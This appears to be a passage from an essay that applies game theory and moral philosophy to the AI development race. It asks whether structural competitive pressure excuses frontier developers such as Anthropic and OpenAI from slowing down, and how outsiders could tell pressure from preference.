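Five months before those endorsements, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* what exactly made coordination difficult. Grace writes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all say AI is a huge danger, yet all seem to give in to the arms race. They are rich, clever and powerful, and one is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. If they talked and decided to pause together, Grace thinks they would probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to police the pause. China's leader would also have to agree, but Grace suggests that at least one of them may be able to contact him or offer something he wants.

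Each side in a prisoner's dilemma gains by breaking its promise, so talking is not enough. Olson expected a group of this size to need some organisation. The four developers also cannot rewrite antitrust law or sign a treaty with China. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that on the day of Amodei's September essay, Altman said the industry had to put egos and competition aside and suggested that a coordinated plan might come soon. Twelve weeks later, there was still no joint plan that limited the speed of development.

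But these obstacles are only part of the answer to Grace's question, which was about people who had decided that they wanted to pause together. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. If a leader doesn't want a joint pause, we don't need a coordination failure to explain its absence. At most, structural pressure can explain why the companies have not slowed down as much as their leaders say they would like.

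### Is there anything to win?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not in the racer's own interest. They write mainly about states that hope for a "decisive strategic advantage", or enough power to dominate everyone else. A state with AI at capability level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. A rival that falls behind can also steal the leading model or sabotage a data centre. Racing also undermines safety research. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are of little use to a developer under too much pressure to stop, and if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation.

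These are good reasons to prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but both sides in a prisoner's dilemma already prefer it. The reasons do not show that restraint is better when the rival will race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no stand on that case, but reply that no rival is certain to race and that one side's choice affects the other's.

In the payoffs described earlier, a developer gets 3 if both restrain or if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it restrains alone. Suppose there is a 20% chance that B restrains if A races. A's expected payoff from racing is then 1.4 (20% of 3 plus 80% of 1). Its expected payoff from restraint is 3 times the chance that B restrains in response, so A does better to restrain if that chance is above about 47%. This argument against racing applies to a developer whose rivals can see what it does and may follow, but not to one whose rivals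 would race whatever it did.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that the competition between America and China has no finish line. They argue that a lead in military AI would be temporary unless the leader used it to conquer or permanently disable its rival. Knowledge also spreads between competitors. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that a few technologies, such as stealth aircraft, have stayed exclusive for decades, but these depend on factories and manufacturing skills that are harder to copy.

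Competitive pressure does not need a finish line, though. States competed for company charters without one, and a developer that loses customers and investors suffers whether or not anyone can win for good. Still, it matters whether Arbel and Tokson are right that AI competition has no end. If they are, developers should find restraint easier to sustain, because the threat of a future race deters cheating best when there is no last round.

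They discuss one exception, AI that improves itself, which could turn a small lead into a lasting one. They doubt that it would, since returns usually diminish and AI also needs chips and electricity. But their article appeared in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei dates to that summer, and the exception now looks harder to dismiss. In any case, a developer that expects the leader to stay ahead will act on that belief, whether or not it is true.

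### Can talk create a race?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one, and looked for descriptions that would encourage collaboration. Arbel and Tokson went further and suggested that race talk may be a "hyperstition", a belief that comes true through the actions it inspires. When one country spends more to win, the security dilemma leads the other to spend more too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that a true race to AGI had not begun, partly because governments were investing relatively little and researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries. If they were right, a state that prepared to win such a race might start it.

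Whether talk can do this depends on the game the developers are in. In the stag hunt described earlier, A holds back only if it is at least 71% sure that B will too, so a speech that lowered A's confidence from 75% to 65% would be enough to start a race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same speech would not change A's choice, because A races whatever it expects B to do.

Where talk of a race does matter, a developer cannot escape it by being sceptical, because it still has to deal with rivals who believe it. But politicians and executives who spread that belief for votes or money bear some responsibility for the pressure they later complain about. Arbel and Tokson add that a race can be "a convenient alibi" for laboratories that neglect safety.

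### Concern and commercial interest

Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, either people with a stake in Anthropic would pay the evaluators' salaries, or the evaluators would earn far less than the staff around them and would eventually apply for jobs at the company.

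Most of this fits the structural account. Karpf thinks commercial pressure distorts good intentions in predictable ways, which implies that a replacement would be affected too, and he wants government enforcement, which would change the payoffs. The disagreement is over how much choice the pressure left. Altman postponed OpenAI's share sale, citing safety work, while Anthropic went ahead and was trading on the stock market by late November. Two chief executives under similar pressure chose differently, so pressure alone did not determine the decision. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI had just had serious security failures and 2026 may have been a bad year for it to sell shares anyway.

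Investors may also mind restraint less than executives fear. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, and would delay its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading after a modest announcement is weak evidence, but it contrasts with the fall in AI stocks after the September essay.

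### How much concern is enough?

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, concern for a rival changes a developer's choice only if it is strong enough. If each developer adds a fraction w of its rival's payoff to its own, the results are worth this much to A:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| A races | 5 | 1 + w |

If B restrains, A prefers restraint when 3 + 3w > 5, or w > 2/3. If B races, A prefers restraint when 5w > 1 + w, or w > 1/4. So whatever B does, racing is still A's best choice if w is below 1/4, and restraint is A's best choice if w is above 2/3.

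Between those values, each developer restrains only if the other races. With w at 1/2, for example, A would get 2.5 by restraining against a racing rival and only 1.5 by racing too. This is a game of chicken, with two stable outcomes. In each, one developer races and the other restrains, and both would rather be the one that races. If neither knows who will restrain, there is also an equilibrium in which each restrains with probability 2/3, and they both race one time in nine.

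Moderate concern for a rival therefore helps, but it doesn't produce joint restraint. When one developer gives way, the two payoffs add up to 5, compared with 2 in a joint race and 6 under joint restraint. If A has this much concern and B has none, B always races and A always gives way, so B gets 5 and A gets 0.

The effect of concern for the public depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose A counts the harm from a race as a loss of 3. If each racer does that much harm separately, racing alone is worth 2 to A (5 minus 3), less than the 3 from joint restraint, and joining a race that B has started also leaves A worse off. A therefore restrains whatever B does. But suppose the harm is the same whether one developer races or two. A still restrains if B does. If B races, however, the harm happens anyway, and A gets −2 by racing and −3 by restraining, so A races too. The same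 concern now produces a stag hunt, only because A believes its own restraint would prevent nothing once B is racing.

### "If we do not, someone else will"

That belief is true if another developer would do the same thing at about the same time and just as dangerously, and if the first developer's stopping would not make the other slow down or learn less. The two leading companies came close to this situation in November 2026. If Anthropic had cancelled Fable 5.2, customers could have had a roughly equal model from OpenAI about a week later.

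More often the belief is only partly true, because stopping delays the frontier. If a leader three months ahead of its rivals stops, they take three months to reach the same level. The delay is longer if they had been learning from the leader's releases, as DeepSeek did from o1. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, which implies that falling back would slow it somewhat.

Smaller acts of restraint would cause shorter delays. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) estimated these delays with a model built by the AI Futures Project. Applying the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The six-week pretraining delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since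 other research would continue, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

In autumn 2026 the question of whether to stop alone became a public argument about "SURA" ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"). Scott Alexander, who wrote the Moloch essay, opposed it because he wanted to leave room for a "plan C", in which careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can, spend their lead on making it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this amounts to the same thing as openly trying to dominate the world through AI, because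 both plans assume that "we are the good guys". Plan C also has the weakness of the race in which each developer thinks it is the careful one, since two companies that adopt the plan each have to outrun the other.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company pause alone and on its own terms, move its staff to safety and product work, and resume training if nobody follows. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a developer that tries this for one quarter loses 1, because it gets 0 instead of 1 while its rival races. If the rival follows and both keep to restraint, the developer gains 2 in every later quarter. If d, the weight on next quarter's payoffs, is 0.9, those gains are worth 18 today, so the trial is worthwhile if there is more than about a 6% chance that the rival will follow. If the developer expects the race to end soon and d is only 0.6, that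 chance must be more than 33%. This calculation leaves out any ground the developer permanently loses during the trial, which could matter a lot between closely matched companies.

Even when someone else really would do the work, that does not settle who is responsible for it. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. Anyone who judges actions only by their results will probably tell George to take the job. Williams thought this ignored the important fact that George himself would be making the weapons, against his deepest convictions.

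Writers on AI divide in a similar way. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, holds that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, allows for exceptions but says that continuing to build something that might kill everyone requires "a damn good reason". People who care only about results can accept the replacement argument, but they then need evidence that it is true in the particular case, including how long stopping would delay things.

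Structural pressure also fails as an excuse when every developer can claim it. Suppose each of five developers can truthfully say that the other four would have built the same dangerous system. If that excused each of them, nobody would be responsible for something the five did together. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances. By that standard, a company that blames structural pressure should be working hard to reduce it.

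### Telling pressure from preference

A developer that races because it has to usually looks the same as one that races because it wants to. They should behave differently when the pressure eases, and three kinds of behaviour could help outsiders tell them apart.

One way to tell if structural pressure is a reason or an excuse is to see whether a developer uses a lead to slow down. Pressure from rivals is weakest when they are far behind, so a company that keeps going at full speed with a secure lead cannot put all the blame on them. If a company slows down until its rivals are close, that is good evidence that it meant it when it said it wanted to slow down, unless it was just short of chips or repairing a fault.

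The difficulty is that leads are short and a developer may be saving its lead for later. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic's actions show that it plans to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead for safety research, but expects that lead to be less than a month. Until it uses its lead, a company with this plan behaves just like one that will never slow down. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up "substantial chunks" of its lead at many points, but outsiders would need to know how large those were to judge this. The measures of 30 November are more impressive as a sacrifice because OpenAI had roughly caught up by then, though they were a small one by Lifland's estimates.

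Another test is whether a developer accepts a conditional offer that outsiders can verify. Anthropic is in a good position to make one because, as Häggström points out, it wants longer waits but will not adopt them without guarantees that its competitors will do the same. It could offer to extend its wait from 14 days to 60 once OpenAI adopts the same wait and evaluators inside both companies confirm it. A rival that wants restraint but is afraid of acting alone should accept. A refusal could mean that the rival prefers to race, objects to the terms, distrusts the evaluators or fears an antitrust suit, and a counter-offer would help show which.

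Accepting an offer of a conditional pause would not show that a developer cares about the public, because even a selfish developer in a prisoner's dilemma prefers a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1 and should welcome a deal that binds both sides. Irving warns that conditional pauses are not strictly easier to obtain than unilateral ones, because companies have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what others are doing, which they rarely do. An offer with a fixed date and one measurable action would reduce this problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed staged limits. Their proposal was closer to an invitation to negotiate than to an offer of this kind, so Anthropic's criticism of the suggested measure doesn't count as a refusal.

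The last test is whether a developer supports rules that would bind it as well as its rivals. A company held back only by the fear of acting alone should welcome such rules, because they remove that fear. Amodei's proposed law would do this. Mowshowitz also quotes him as saying that states should remain free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm caused by their carelessness.

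But companies can support rules for selfish reasons. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) calls Amodei's slowdown a moat. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares his proposals to a drug company designing an approval process so expensive that cheap generic drugs never reach the market. Public support can also differ from what a company asks for in private. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill.

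Opposition is just as hard to interpret, since a developer that wants restraint may still object to a badly written rule. Looking at which companies the rule would burden is more informative. A company that already does what a rule requires loses little by supporting it, and the rule may hurt its competitors. Support would be much more convincing if the rule burdened the company more than its rivals, as when a company in the lead lobbies for a speed limit that applies only to whichever developer is ahead.
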